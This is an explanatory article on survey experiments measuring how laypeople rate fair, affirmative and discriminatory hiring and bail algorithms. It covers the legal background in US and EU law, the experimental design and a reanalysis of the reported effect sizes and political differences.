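# Public attitudes to fair, affirmative and discriminatory hiring algorithms

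## What do these experiments describe, and what do they measure?

A hiring algorithm is a computer program that scores job applicants to help employers decide whom to interview. Reporters and researchers have found that some of these programs disadvantage women and other groups, and computer scientists have responded with methods for making them fairer. Psychologists and computer scientists also study what the public considers fairer, mostly through survey experiments in which people read a short description of an algorithm and then rate it.

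*Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to this subject. The researchers asked 598 US residents about an algorithm that helps companies choose whom to interview, and another 595 about one that helps courts decide on bail. Some participants read that the algorithm treats demographic groups equally, some that it favours historically marginalised groups, and some that it favours historically privileged ones. Public debate is mostly about algorithms that favour marginalised groups, which some people see as a remedy for past discrimination and others as further discrimination.

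### How a screening algorithm learns

The hiring experiment describes a fairly ordinary tool. Its developers start with old applications to several companies, each paired with the recruiters' decision. Software searches these records for features of a résumé or cover letter that tended to go with a yes, and gives each feature a weight. For each new application, the program combines the weights into a score, and a higher score is supposed to mean a better candidate for that job. The program recommends the top scorers for interview, and people at the company handle the rest of the hiring process.

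A high score means that an applicant resembles people whom earlier recruiters liked, not necessarily that the applicant is "better", because the program has a record of whom recruiters picked but not of who would have done the job well. Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) gives Amazon's résumé-reviewing model as an example. The model did not distinguish between male and female applicants, but Amazon had hired very few engineers from women's colleges, and the model learned to mark down applications that mentioned one.

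Hiding an applicant's group from a hiring program does not reliably prevent unfairness and can make it worse. *Affirmative Algorithms* (Ho and Xiang, 2020) describes a hypothetical technology company whose algorithm predicts job performance partly from the number of elective computer science courses on a transcript. Majority candidates who took more electives tend to perform better. Minority candidates have taken fewer, partly because they felt alienated in the curriculum, and the number barely predicts their performance. Without group information, the program fits one line to all candidates, relies heavily on electives, and rejects minority candidates who would have done well. With group information, it can fit a separate line for each group, which makes it more accurate and, by many definitions, fairer. The data are invented, but the example shows that a program can use group membership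 without giving anyone a bonus.

### Three designs and one interview

Lima and colleagues gave every participant the same description of the screening tool. Everyone outside the control group then read one more paragraph about how the tool handles applicants with similar qualifications. The *fair* design is equally likely to recommend any of these applicants, whatever their demographic group. The *affirmative* design is more likely to recommend those from historically marginalised groups, and the *discriminatory* design is more likely to recommend those from historically privileged groups. Participants did not see the labels "affirmative" or "discriminatory" applied to the algorithm they rated, because those words might have influenced their answers.

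Suppose Dana, from a historically marginalised group, and Paul, from a historically privileged one, both score 80 out of 100, and the company has one interview left to offer.

- Under the fair design each has an even chance. Over 100 such pairs, the candidates in Dana's position get about 50 of the interviews.
- An affirmative algorithm might add 5 points to Dana's score. She then leads 85 to 80 and gets the interview every time.
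- A discriminatory algorithm might add the 5 points to Paul's score, and he gets it every time.

If Paul scores 83 instead, a 5-point bonus still puts Dana ahead, but an affirmative algorithm that only breaks ties gives Paul the interview. The wording participants read fits both versions, since it doesn't specify how close similar qualifications must be or how much "more likely" means. Two people who rate the affirmative algorithm may therefore have quite different designs in mind.

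The wording also leaves the purpose of the preference open. Participants read that the algorithm "was found to be prioritizing" one set of groups, which sounds more like an audit finding than a policy somebody chose. They are not told whether anyone designed the preference or what it is meant to achieve, both of which an advocate of affirmative algorithms would presumably want to explain. Participants are therefore rating something closer to a preference with no stated aim than to a remedy.

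### Unequal treatment and unequal results

US lawyers distinguish two kinds of discrimination by employers. *Disparate treatment* means treating someone differently because of a characteristic such as race or sex. *Disparate impact* arises when a neutral employment practice disproportionately harms a protected class, as the law firm Epstein Becker Green defines it in *The Death of Disparate Impact*. Another firm, Parsons Behle & Latimer, gives a standard example in *DOJ Issues Opinion Stating EEOC Disparate Impact Guidelines Are Unconstitutional* (2026). A rule that employees must be able to lift 100 pounds applies to everyone but excludes more women than men, and the employer has to justify it by business necessity.

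The affirmative and discriminatory designs both involve disparate treatment on their face. The fair design does not, but it can easily have a disparate impact. Say 100 people from each of two groups apply, and 40 from the privileged group and 20 from the marginalised group reach the cut-off of 80 points. The algorithm recommends all 60. Nobody loses out to a rival with the same score, but the marginalised group gets interviews at half the rate of the privileged group. If the scores reflect the habits of earlier recruiters, as they did at Amazon, part of that gap comes from past discrimination.

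"Fair" has a narrow meaning in this experiment, as Lima and colleagues acknowledge. They chose disparate treatment because a stated preference for one group is easy to notice, whereas participants would have had to work out a disparate impact for themselves. People might rate other notions of fairness differently, such as those that compare error rates between groups.

### Where the idea of an affirmative algorithm comes from

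Affirmative action policies aim to raise the participation of disadvantaged groups, for instance by making group membership one of the criteria for selection. Legal scholars applied the idea to algorithms before ethicists did, partly as a warning. Ho and Xiang observed that the leading methods for making algorithms fairer use group membership in a kind of point system. Some set a different cut-off for each group, and others rescale test scores until the gap between groups disappears. Lowering a group's cut-off from 80 to 75 has the same effect as adding 5 points to each member's score, and they argued that a court would probably regard either as affirmative action.

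That spelled legal trouble even in 2020. The Supreme Court had struck down the University of Michigan's practice of giving underrepresented minorities 20 points on a 150-point admissions scale, while it let the university's law school consider race as part of a "holistic" reading of each application. An algorithm works with explicit weights, so it looks much more like the point scale. The way out that Ho and Xiang proposed runs through a different line of cases, on government contracting, where courts have allowed explicit racial preferences that remedy a public body's own past discrimination. On that footing an organisation would need strong evidence of its part in causing the present gap, and the size of the adjustment would have to match. (Their argument concerns government bodies first of all, though they think much of it carries over to private employers.)

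Kim, in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022), argues that a design that takes account of race is not automatically a form of discrimination, and that only a design that a court finds to discriminate needs the heavy justification that affirmative action requires. Kim also argues that there was never a neutral algorithm to tamper with, because the program reflected its makers' choices from the beginning. The elective-course example supports Kim's view, since fitting two lines instead of one corrects a mistake about minority candidates, and it seems odd to call that a preference. Dana's 5 points are harder to describe as a correction, at least if her original 80 was accurate.

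Zhang (2022) makes the moral case in *Affirmative Algorithms*, using the example of bail. Courts in much of the United States use algorithms to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime before trial. Zhang argues that the result is unjust even if the algorithm makes the same proportion of errors for Black and white defendants. In Zhang's account, wrongly detaining someone does more damage in a neighbourhood where many people are already in jail, because families lose income and support and the social networks through which people find work fall apart. The argument draws on the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's theory of relational equality, which holds that people can deal with one another as equals only if they all have certain basic capabilities, such as safety, education and a free choice of occupation. Zhang concludes that a fair algorithm would slightly lower the risk scores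 of Black defendants, even if the arrest data contained no racial bias and even if the change somewhat reduced accuracy.

This claim is much stronger than the one about elective courses, since it asks for more than correcting errors. It also needs extra argument before it applies to hiring, because applicants compete for interviews, and the one Dana gains is one Paul loses. Defendants don't compete for bail, since releasing one takes nothing from another. Lima and colleagues chose their settings for this difference, using hiring in their first experiment and bail in their second.

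The legal standing of the three designs depends on whether the favoured group is defined by a protected trait such as race or sex, which the experiment's descriptions do not specify. If it is, the discriminatory design is unlawful in both the United States and the European Union. The fair design is lawful on its face in both, though an employer may still face a claim over unequal results (called disparate impact in US law and indirect discrimination in EU law). US federal agencies are retreating from such claims. In June 2026 the Justice Department advised the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the employment part of the Civil Rights Act, that its disparate-impact guidelines are unconstitutional. The opinion does not change the statute, and people can still bring private claims, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines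 Violate the Constitution* (2026). Lima and colleagues think the affirmative design would likely be illegal in the United States, given the Supreme Court's 2023 rulings against race-conscious university admissions. In a statement of 30 June, the EEOC (2026) has since announced a vote to rescind its 1979 guidelines, which had protected employers who took race or sex into account to widen opportunity. J. J. Keller's *EEOC rescinds guidance on voluntary affirmative action plans* (2026) points out that the vote cannot reverse the Supreme Court's older *Weber* and *Johnson* decisions, which favoured some voluntary plans. EU law leaves more room for "positive action". The EU's Court of Justice rejected an automatic preference for equally qualified women in *Kalanke* (1995), then accepted one in *Marschall* (1997) that an individual man's circumstances could override. An affirmative algorithm that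 settles every tie by itself looks closer to the rule in *Kalanke*. Lima and colleagues, citing *The Neutrality Fallacy* (2024) by Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues, say only that EU law could allow such systems.

### How a vignette experiment works

Psychologists call a short description of this kind a vignette. In a vignette experiment, researchers randomly assign each participant one version to read. With enough people, the readers of each version will on average be similar in politics, age and general feelings about computers. If the groups' ratings differ by more than chance would explain, the difference comes from the text.

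The control group provides the baseline. Many people may dislike any software that screens job applications, and they would give every version a lower rating. Comparing each version with the control removes the effect of this general dislike. If the control group rates the algorithm's fairness at 3 out of 6 on average, and readers of another version rate it at 2, the extra paragraph in that version lowered the average rating by one point. But the baseline isn't neutral, because people in the control group know that the algorithm learned from past hiring decisions and can guess what it learned.

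Each participant in the experiment rated only one version. Someone who read all of them would see what the study was about and might answer so as to look consistent or decent. They would also judge each algorithm against the others, and a fair algorithm probably looks better beside a discriminatory one than it does alone. With this design, however, no participant ranked the three algorithms. When researchers report that people prefer one algorithm to another, they mean that the people who rated the first gave it higher marks than a different set of people gave the second.

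This design also needs many participants. Lima and colleagues crossed their four versions of the algorithm with three lead-ups to the vignette. Some people first read two paragraphs about companies that turned away marginalised candidates and favoured privileged ones, and then rated how fair hiring is in their country. Others only gave the rating, and the rest went straight to the vignette. This made twelve groups, with about 50 people in each for the hiring study. The researchers calculated that they needed 508 people to have a 95% chance of detecting a small-to-medium interaction, meaning an effect of the lead-up that differs from one algorithm to another. They recruited 600 per study through Prolific, an online panel. In the hiring study, they recruited the people who read the two paragraphs a week after everyone else, so assignment to the lead-ups was not strictly random, although assignment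 to the algorithms was.

### The four ratings

After the vignette, participants rated the algorithm on four measures.

| Measure | Question or statements | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | How fair the algorithm's recommendations are to job candidates | From 0 (not fair at all) to 6 (very fair) |
| Trust | How far the participant trusts the algorithm to make "good-quality recommendations" | From 0 (no trust at all) to 6 (extreme trust) |
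| Objectivity | Four statements: that the recommendations are reasonable and logical, that they "objectively consider all the factors", that they rest on logical analysis, and that they are rational and objective | From -3 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree) |
| Support | How strongly the participant supports or opposes "the algorithm making recommendations" | From -3 (strongly oppose) to 3 (strongly support) |

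An appendix to the paper lists the top of the support scale as 6. This is almost certainly a mistake, since the main text lists it as 3, which matches the -3 at the bottom.

The scales can't be read in the same way. Zero on the support scale means neutral, so a negative average shows opposition. The midpoint of the fairness scale is 3, but participants had no indication that 3 means "neither fair nor unfair", so an average of 2.5 is hard to interpret without the control group's average for comparison.

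The questions also measure different things. The fairness question covers job candidates in general, Paul as well as Dana, and is about the algorithm making recommendations rather than the preference itself. The trust question is about whether the recommendations are good. Someone could think it right to favour Dana but doubt that the algorithm can assess a cover letter, or trust its recommendations but oppose its use because a person ought to decide. Objectivity is the only measure with several items, and answers to its four statements were very closely correlated. Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 as the correlation between items increases, was 0.95, so participants seem to have answered the statements more or less as a single question.

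### Fair in what respect?

Researchers who study fairness in organisations usually distinguish several kinds. *Distributive* fairness concerns who gets what, which here means whether the right person gets the interview. *Procedural* fairness concerns whether the decision followed consistent, unbiased rules and used accurate information. *Interpersonal* fairness concerns whether applicants were treated with respect and dignity. Dana and Paul might both feel slighted if no human read their applications, whichever of them the algorithm recommended.

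An affirmative algorithm can be fair on one of these dimensions and unfair on another. Paul has a procedural complaint because two equal scores led to unequal chances. Zhang expects the same complaint about bail and answers that a procedure can treat like cases differently and still serve substantive justice. A defender of the affirmative design in hiring could similarly argue that the rule treats applicants unevenly but makes the overall distribution of jobs more even.

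Lima and colleagues did ask about all three dimensions, but only about hiring in the participants' own country. Some participants answered before the vignette, and all of them answered after it, when they were asked to suppose that the algorithm was in use there. The distributive items are not neutral between the designs either. Participants judged whether people with similar qualifications have the same chance of being hired and whether different demographic groups are equally likely to be hired. If the items are taken literally, an affirmative algorithm fails this test just as a discriminatory one does, unless the participant believes that the rest of the hiring process is still biased in the opposite direction and that the algorithm offsets that bias.

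Participants answered only one question about the algorithm itself, on how fair it was. The same low rating for the affirmative design could come from someone who minds Paul losing the interview or from someone who would accept that result but dislikes software that sorts people by group.

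## How are fair, affirmative and discriminatory hiring algorithms rated?

In the hiring experiment, participants rated the fair algorithm highest and the discriminatory algorithm lowest on all four measures. The affirmative algorithm's ratings were roughly halfway between the two. In the bail experiment, participants rated the affirmative algorithm barely higher than the discriminatory one.

### Who took part and what they read

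Lima and colleagues required participants to speak fluent English and to have completed at least 50 tasks on Prolific, with 95% or more approved. They dropped people who failed an attention check or who could not say at the end what kind of decision they had read about. That left 598 people in the hiring experiment, or about 150 for each version of the algorithm.

The affirmative and discriminatory versions differ in only two phrases. In the affirmative version, the algorithm prioritises groups "historically discriminated against in hiring decisions", and in the discriminatory version, it prioritises groups "historically favored in hiring decisions". The next sentence refers to "historically marginalized groups" in the first and "historically privileged groups" in the second. Apart from chance, any difference in ratings between the two versions can therefore only come from who benefits.

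The fair version differs from the other two in more than one way. Its readers learned that the algorithm treats "members of all demographic groups equally", with no mention of history. If people rate it above the affirmative version, they may dislike the preference for marginalised groups, but they may also be reacting to the affirmative version's reminder of past discrimination or to the appeal of the word "equally".

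The study seems to exist only as a preprint. It is not in Lima's full publication list from May 2025 (Lima, 2025) or among the recent papers selected on Lima's homepage, which run into 2026. *Lay Perceptions of Algorithmic Discrimination in the Context of Systemic Injustice* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2025), a conference paper from the same year, is easy to confuse with it but describes a separate experiment.

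### The ratings in the hiring experiment

For each measure, the researchers ran an analysis of variance, which compares the differences between the four groups' average ratings with the variation within each group. If the version made no difference, the ratio of the two, called F, would be close to 1. It was 45.6 for fairness, 32.2 for trust, 45.8 for objectivity and 38.7 for support, so the differences are very unlikely to be due to chance. The three lead-ups to the vignette had no detectable effect on these ratings, and the gaps reported below are averages across all three.

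The researchers then compared the four versions in pairs, which took six tests. Running more tests raises the risk that at least one gap looks significant by luck, so they used a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by six. (A p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the two versions had the same effect.) A gap counts as significant if its corrected p-value is below 0.05.

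| Gap in average rating, hiring | Fairness | Trust | Objectivity | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair minus discriminatory | 2.11 | 1.68 | 1.92 | 2.02 |
| Fair minus affirmative | 1.22 | 0.67 | 1.07 | 0.94 |
| Fair minus control | 0.67 | 0.44* | 0.41* | 0.59 |
| Control minus affirmative | 0.55 | 0.23* | 0.66 | 0.34* |
| Control minus discriminatory | 1.44 | 1.24 | 1.51 | 1.43 |
| Affirmative minus discriminatory | 0.90 | 1.01 | 0.85 | 1.09 |

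*Not significant after the correction.*

All four scales have seven points, so a lead of 2.11 is about a third of the length of the scale. Lima and colleagues conclude that people view fair algorithms favourably and denounce discriminatory ones. The gaps between ratings support that ranking, but they don't show whether people approve or disapprove of either algorithm. A two-point lead in support could mean that people mildly favour the fair algorithm and mildly oppose the discriminatory one, or that they strongly favour the first and are indifferent to the second. Telling these apart requires the average ratings, which the researchers present in a chart but not in their tables.

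*Like Human, Like Algorithm* (Sarial‐Abi and Giannetti, 2026) describes earlier evidence on reactions to discriminatory algorithms as conflicting. In some studies, people did not respond negatively to these algorithms, even when they belonged to legally protected groups themselves. Participants in the hiring experiment, who rated the discriminatory algorithm poorly, were told its preference explicitly, which probably made a negative reaction more likely.

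### How large are these gaps?

Lima and colleagues report the size of the effect as partial eta squared. For fairness, differences between versions account for 360 units of variation (a sum of squared differences) and disagreement within experimental groups accounts for 1,541, so partial eta squared is 360 / (360 + 1,541), or 0.19. It is also 0.19 for objectivity, 0.17 for support and 0.14 for trust. Psychologists conventionally call values of about 0.14 or more large.

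The remaining four-fifths or so of the variation in fairness ratings is among people who read the same text. Partial eta squared also combines all four versions, and much of its size comes from the discriminatory algorithm, whose ratings are far from the rest. Readers can therefore infer little from it about the affirmative algorithm.

For that, it is more useful to divide each gap by the standard deviation, a measure of how far ratings typically fall from their average. The residual standard deviation, the spread left after accounting for the version and the lead-up, is about 1.62 points for fairness (the square root of 2.63, the residual variance in the researchers' analysis) and between 1.52 and 1.66 for the other measures.

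| Lead of the fair algorithm, in standard deviations | Fairness | Trust | Objectivity | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over the affirmative algorithm | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Over the discriminatory algorithm | 1.30 | 1.09 | 1.26 | 1.22 |

If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader of the fair version will give a higher fairness rating than a randomly chosen reader of the affirmative version about 70% of the time. For trust, the figure is about 62%, fairly close to the 50% expected by chance. A reader of the fair version will give a higher fairness rating than a reader of the discriminatory version about 82% of the time.

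### Where the affirmative algorithm falls between the other two

Someone who objects to every group preference equally would rate the affirmative algorithm as low as the discriminatory one. Someone who objects only to favouring the privileged would rate it as high as the fair one. To see which is closer to the average view, put the discriminatory algorithm at 0% and the fair algorithm at 100%:

position = (affirmative − discriminatory) ÷ (fair − discriminatory)

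On fairness, the affirmative algorithm's rating was about 42% of the way from the discriminatory algorithm's rating to the fair algorithm's (0.90 ÷ 2.11). The equivalent figures were 44% for objectivity, 54% for support and 60% for trust. Participants therefore rated favouring marginalised groups above favouring privileged ones, but they rated the affirmative algorithm's fairness slightly closer to that of the discriminatory algorithm than to that of the fair one.

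Based on the published standard errors, these percentages have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way for fairness and 18 for trust.

The 42% average could also come from divided opinion rather than from lukewarm participants. It would be the same if 42 of every 100 participants rated the affirmative algorithm like the fair one and the other 58 rated it like the discriminatory one. Ratings of the affirmative algorithm would then be more spread out than ratings of the others. By a rough calculation, the standard deviation for fairness would be about 1.9 instead of 1.6. Lima and colleagues' tables pool the spread across versions, so they don't show whether the public was divided or ambivalent. The political differences the researchers found suggest at least some division.

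### Why might it do better on trust and support?

The affirmative algorithm scores higher than the discriminatory one by a similar amount on all four measures, between 0.85 and 1.09 points. Its gap with the fair algorithm varies more, at 1.22 points on fairness but only 0.67 on trust.

One possible explanation is the wording of the questions. Dana and Paul have similar qualifications, so a company that interviews Dana gets an equally good candidate. Someone who resents the preference could still trust the algorithm to make "good-quality recommendations". The fairness question also concerns how the algorithm treats Paul. It is also hard to agree that recommendations "objectively consider all the factors" when group membership decides between two similar candidates.

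But this can't be the whole explanation, because it would also apply to the discriminatory algorithm. That algorithm also chooses among similarly qualified people, yet participants trusted it 1.24 points less than the control algorithm. They all read that the algorithm had learned from companies' past decisions, so they may have seen its preference for historically favoured groups as inherited prejudice and suspected that it would misjudge candidates in other ways too. A preference for marginalised groups is harder to explain as a copy of past habits, and some participants may have assumed that somebody had corrected the algorithm on purpose.

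This is only a guess about what people inferred. The researchers asked participants to explain fair, affirmative and discriminatory algorithms in their own words. Those answers might help to test the guess, but the researchers did not analyse them.

Support is a more general judgement. A participant could think the affirmative algorithm somewhat unfair to Paul and still support it because it might open up jobs to people who have had trouble getting them. Political values probably affect support more than they affect judgements about logic. More liberal participants rated the affirmative algorithm higher only on trust and support.

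The difference between measures could also be partly noise. The margins of error for 42% and 60% overlap, but that doesn't rule out a real difference, because the same people gave both ratings. Lima and colleagues did not test the difference. The bail experiment gives some evidence that it is real, since the affirmative algorithm again did slightly better on trust and support than on fairness and objectivity.

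### What people assume when nobody mentions groups

On the same scale from discriminatory to fair, the control algorithm is at 68% for fairness, 74% for trust, 79% for objectivity and 71% for support. So by default, people rate a hiring algorithm closer to a fair one than to a discriminatory one.

Learning that the algorithm treats groups equally raised its fairness rating by 0.67 points compared with the control group, which suggests that some control participants suspected it did not. Learning that it prefers privileged groups lowered the rating by more, 1.44 points. The control rating was therefore about 68% of the way from the discriminatory algorithm's rating to the fair algorithm's. A person might give that rating if they thought there was about a two-thirds chance that the algorithm was fair and a one-third chance that it was discriminatory.

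An expert might be more suspicious of the control algorithm because it learned from past hiring decisions, as Amazon's model did. Most people may not make that connection, or may not care much about it. In a separate experiment, *Lay Perceptions*, Lima and colleagues explained to participants that algorithms learn from past human decisions, but this had no effect on their views.

People rated the fair algorithm significantly higher than the control on fairness and support, but not on trust or objectivity. The corrected p-values for trust and objectivity are 0.09 and 0.12, though both differences would have been significant without the correction. Lima and colleagues write that people in both experiments preferred fair algorithms to ones whose outcomes were unknown. For hiring, this is true of fairness and support but uncertain for trust and objectivity. *Perceptions of algorithmic criteria*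 (2024) reports a similar result from another hiring study, in which people thought an algorithm explicitly blind to applicants' demographic characteristics was fairer than one with no stated approach to fairness.

The comparison between the affirmative and control algorithms is probably the most relevant one for an employer deciding whether to reveal that its algorithm favours marginalised groups. The affirmative algorithm scores significantly lower on fairness (by 0.55 points) and objectivity (by 0.66). It also scores lower on trust (by 0.23) and support (by 0.34), but these gaps are small enough to be due to chance. A real loss of support is still possible, since even without the correction, the 95% confidence interval runs from almost no loss to a loss of about 0.7 points. The experiment therefore shows that revealing the preference makes an algorithm seem less fair, but not whether it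 also makes people less willing to see the algorithm used.

The two preferences can also be compared by how much each lowered ratings relative to the control, which gave no information about how groups are treated. A preference for marginalised groups lowered the algorithm's fairness rating by 38% as much as a preference for privileged groups did. The figure is 44% for objectivity, 24% for support and 19% for trust. The affirmative algorithm looks somewhat better by this standard than it does at "42% of the way to fair", because the assurance of equal treatment raises the fair algorithm's rating. Neither standard is the correct one, since the affirmative algorithm can be compared either with one that promises equal treatment or with one described without that information.

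### The same preference in bail decisions

The 595 participants in the bail experiment read about an algorithm that recommends which defendants to release on bail. It first estimates each defendant's risk of reoffending within two years from their current charges and criminal record. In the affirmative and discriminatory versions, the algorithm is more likely to recommend release for members of the favoured groups than for other defendants with similar charges and records.

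The version people read had a slightly larger effect on their ratings than it had in hiring, with a partial eta squared of 0.24 for fairness, 0.16 for trust, 0.18 for objectivity and 0.20 for support.

| Gap in average rating, bail | Fairness | Trust | Objectivity | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair minus discriminatory | 2.24 | 1.80 | 1.75 | 2.08 |
| Fair minus affirmative | 1.99 | 1.47 | 1.56 | 1.71 |
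| Fair minus control | 1.14 | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Control minus affirmative | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Control minus discriminatory | 1.09 | 0.92 | 1.18 | 1.27 |
| Affirmative minus discriminatory | 0.25* | 0.33* | 0.19* | 0.37* |

*Not significant after the correction.*

The fair algorithm outscores the discriminatory one by nearly the same margin as in hiring. But the affirmative algorithm now scores only slightly higher than the discriminatory one on all four measures, and none of these differences is significant. It also now scores clearly below the control on all four.

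| Position from discriminatory (0%) to fair (100%) | Fairness | Trust | Objectivity | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative, hiring | 42% | 60% | 44% | 54% |
| Affirmative, bail | 11% | 18% | 11% | 18% |
| Control, hiring | 68% | 74% | 79% | 71% |
| Control, bail | 49% | 51% | 67% | 61% |

A significant gap in one experiment and a non-significant gap in another do not by themselves show that the two gaps differ. Lima and colleagues analysed the experiments separately and did not test this, but it can be checked roughly from their standard errors. The affirmative algorithm's lead over the discriminatory one on fairness was 0.65 points larger in hiring than in bail. If the true leads were equal, a difference that big would come up by chance about once in 70 tries. The evidence from the other three measures is slightly stronger, so the lead is probably smaller in bail.

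Differences between the participants probably don't explain it either. Those in the bail experiment were about three years older on average and slightly more conservative, by 0.21 points on a five-point scale. The political difference would explain less than 0.1 of the 0.65 points, judging by how strongly politics affected the hiring ratings. The effect of age is harder to assess because the researchers did not report how ratings varied with it.

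The control algorithm also seems to be rated worse in bail, though the evidence here is weaker. Participants may well have suspected that bail algorithms are biased unless someone says otherwise, since news reports have accused real risk-scoring programs of wrongly flagging members of minority groups. That suspicion would widen the gap between the ratings of the control and fair algorithms. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports that people see machine adjudication as less fair than human judging, but a general dislike of machines in court does not explain the gap, because it should lower both ratings equally.

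### Is competition the reason?

Lima and colleagues suggest that the affirmative algorithm did better in hiring than in bail decisions because hiring is competitive, so participants, especially liberals, may have felt that historically excluded groups deserve some priority. They add that committing a crime depends more on individual choices, which could make a group preference harder to justify.

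On its face, competition should have the opposite effect, because a preference that denies Paul an interview ought to be harder to accept than a preference for one defendant that takes nothing from the others.

A better version of the explanation involves ties. When Dana and Paul have the same score and one interview is left, the company has to choose between them, and past exclusion may seem as good a reason as any. When two defendants have the same record, the court can release both or detain both, so treating them differently looks arbitrary, whichever group benefits. This would explain why participants rated the affirmative and discriminatory bail algorithms almost alike. It also fits the hiring results, if people accept past exclusion but not past privilege as a reason to favor someone in a tie. But the hiring vignette doesn't include a last interview or a limited number of places, so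 participants would have had to assume that the candidates were competing.

The researchers' point about individual choices is a separate explanation that doesn't depend on competition. People may see a criminal record as the defendant's responsibility and think courts should treat it the same way for everyone, but see a résumé as partly a product of opportunity. People with this view would accept some adjustment for background in hiring and reject it in bail, even if the company had enough interviews for every applicant.

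Bail and hiring also differ in their effect on public safety. Lima and colleagues point out that a defendant released by mistake may harm someone, whereas a bad hiring recommendation mostly hurts the company or a rejected candidate. Participants might therefore be less willing to accept bail decisions based on anything other than risk. The same reasoning applies equally to the discriminatory algorithm, which also releases some defendants for reasons unrelated to their records. If safety were the main concern, the discriminatory algorithm should have been rated further below the fair one in bail than in hiring, but the gap was nearly the same on every measure.

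Participants saw bail decisions in the United States as at least as unfair as hiring decisions. About 400 people in each experiment rated the fairness of these decisions on a scale from -3 to 3, and the average was -0.53 for hiring and -0.69 for bail. If people judged an affirmative algorithm by how much injustice there is to remedy, they should have rated it at least as highly for bail as for hiring.

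People's beliefs about the effects of equal treatment may matter more. In *Breaking Taboos in Fair Machine Learning*, Nyarko, Goel and Sommers (2021) found that many people say they prefer algorithms that ignore protected characteristics such as race and gender, but mainly because they expect this to help marginalised groups. When ignoring those characteristics hurt these groups, respondents no longer saw it as a moral requirement. Lima and colleagues did not tell their participants how equal treatment would affect anyone. Participants may have found it easier to imagine an equally qualified candidate losing out under a neutral hiring algorithm than a defendant losing out under a neutral bail algorithm.

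Two experiments can't separate these explanations, because hiring and bail differ in all of these respects. A direct test would vary the competition within each setting. For hiring, one group of participants could read about a company with one interview left, and another about a company that can interview every qualified applicant. For bail, the groups could read about a supervised-release programme with either one place left or room for everyone. If competition explains the gap between hiring and bail, the affirmative algorithm should be rated higher in both settings when places are scarce. If responsibility for one's record explains it, scarcity should make little difference and the gap should remain.

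## Who approves of affirmative algorithms, and who objects?

In the hiring experiment, ratings varied with participants' politics but not detectably with their race. In the bail experiment, they varied with race but not detectably with politics. Lima and colleagues merge the two results in their abstract, writing that liberals and racial minorities rate affirmative algorithms as positively as fair ones, while conservatives and the dominant racial group rate them as negatively as discriminatory ones. Their tables support the claim about conservatives and White participants. The claim about liberals and racial minorities looks wrong, since both seem to have rated the affirmative algorithm well below the fair one.

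### What a slope difference measures

Participants described their politics on a five-point scale from -2 (conservative) through 0 (moderate) to 2 (liberal). For each version of the algorithm, the researchers fitted a straight line relating the politics of the participants who read about it to their ratings. The slope is the change in the average rating with each step towards the liberal end. If the slope for the discriminatory algorithm were -0.3, the most liberal participants would rate it 1.2 points lower on average than the most conservative ones, who are four steps away.

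A slope difference compares two of these lines, so it measures whether the gap between two algorithms grows or shrinks as people become more liberal. It doesn't measure the size of the gap, because parallel lines have a slope difference of zero whether they lie on top of each other or two points apart.

In hiring, the relationship between political orientation and ratings differed significantly between the affirmative and discriminatory algorithms on all four measures. With each step towards the liberal end of the scale, ratings of the affirmative algorithm rose relative to those of the discriminatory one by about 0.4 points for fairness, trust and objectivity, and by 0.55 points for support. Across the whole scale, the change was 1.7 points for fairness and 2.2 for support. Politics still explains little of the overall variation in ratings. The partial eta squared for its interaction with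 the algorithm version was 0.02 or 0.03, compared with 0.14 to 0.19 for the version alone.

Much of the shift came from the discriminatory algorithm, which more liberal participants rated lower on every measure. They rated the affirmative algorithm higher only on trust and support. Politics made no detectable difference to ratings of the fair and control algorithms.

### Do liberals rate affirmative and fair algorithms alike?

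Lima and colleagues do not tabulate liberals' average ratings, but they publish the gap between two algorithms across all participants and the slope difference, which are enough for an estimate. The average political score in the hiring experiment was about 0.53, so the most liberal participants were 1.47 steps above the average.

gap among the most liberal = average gap − (slope difference × 1.47)

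Participants rated the fair algorithm an average of 1.22 points higher on fairness than the affirmative one, and the slopes differed by 0.04. The estimated gap among the most liberal participants, who were 1.47 steps above the average, is therefore 1.22 − (0.04 × 1.47), or about 1.2 points. The same method gives the gap among the most conservative participants, who were 2.53 steps below the average.

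| Estimated gap, hiring | Fairness | Trust | Objectivity | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most liberal: fair minus affirmative | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Most liberal: affirmative minus discriminatory | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| Most conservative: fair minus affirmative | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Most conservative: affirmative minus discriminatory | -0.2 | -0.1 | -0.1 | -0.3 |

The estimates for liberals have a margin of error of slightly more than half a point either way. It is therefore barely possible that liberals trust the fair and affirmative algorithms equally, but a tie is not possible on the other three measures.

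This calculation assumes that the readers of each version had similar politics on average, which random assignment makes likely, and that ratings change with politics in a straight line. If opinion shifted abruptly near the liberal end, the line would miss some of the shift, but it would have to miss a lot for the fairness gap to vanish among the most liberal participants. The slope difference would need to be about 0.83 points per step, which is about twenty times the actual estimate and far outside its margin of error. A direct check would compare these estimates with the researchers' chart of ratings against politics and with the individual answers.

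The slopes for the affirmative and fair algorithms did not differ significantly on any measure, which means that the gap between their ratings stays roughly constant across the political spectrum. The mistaken claim that liberals rate the two alike may come from misreading this result.

The claim about conservatives is better supported. By this estimate, the most conservative participants rated the affirmative and discriminatory algorithms almost the same on all four measures. The margin of error is larger here (about 0.8 points either way), so they could still modestly prefer one or the other.

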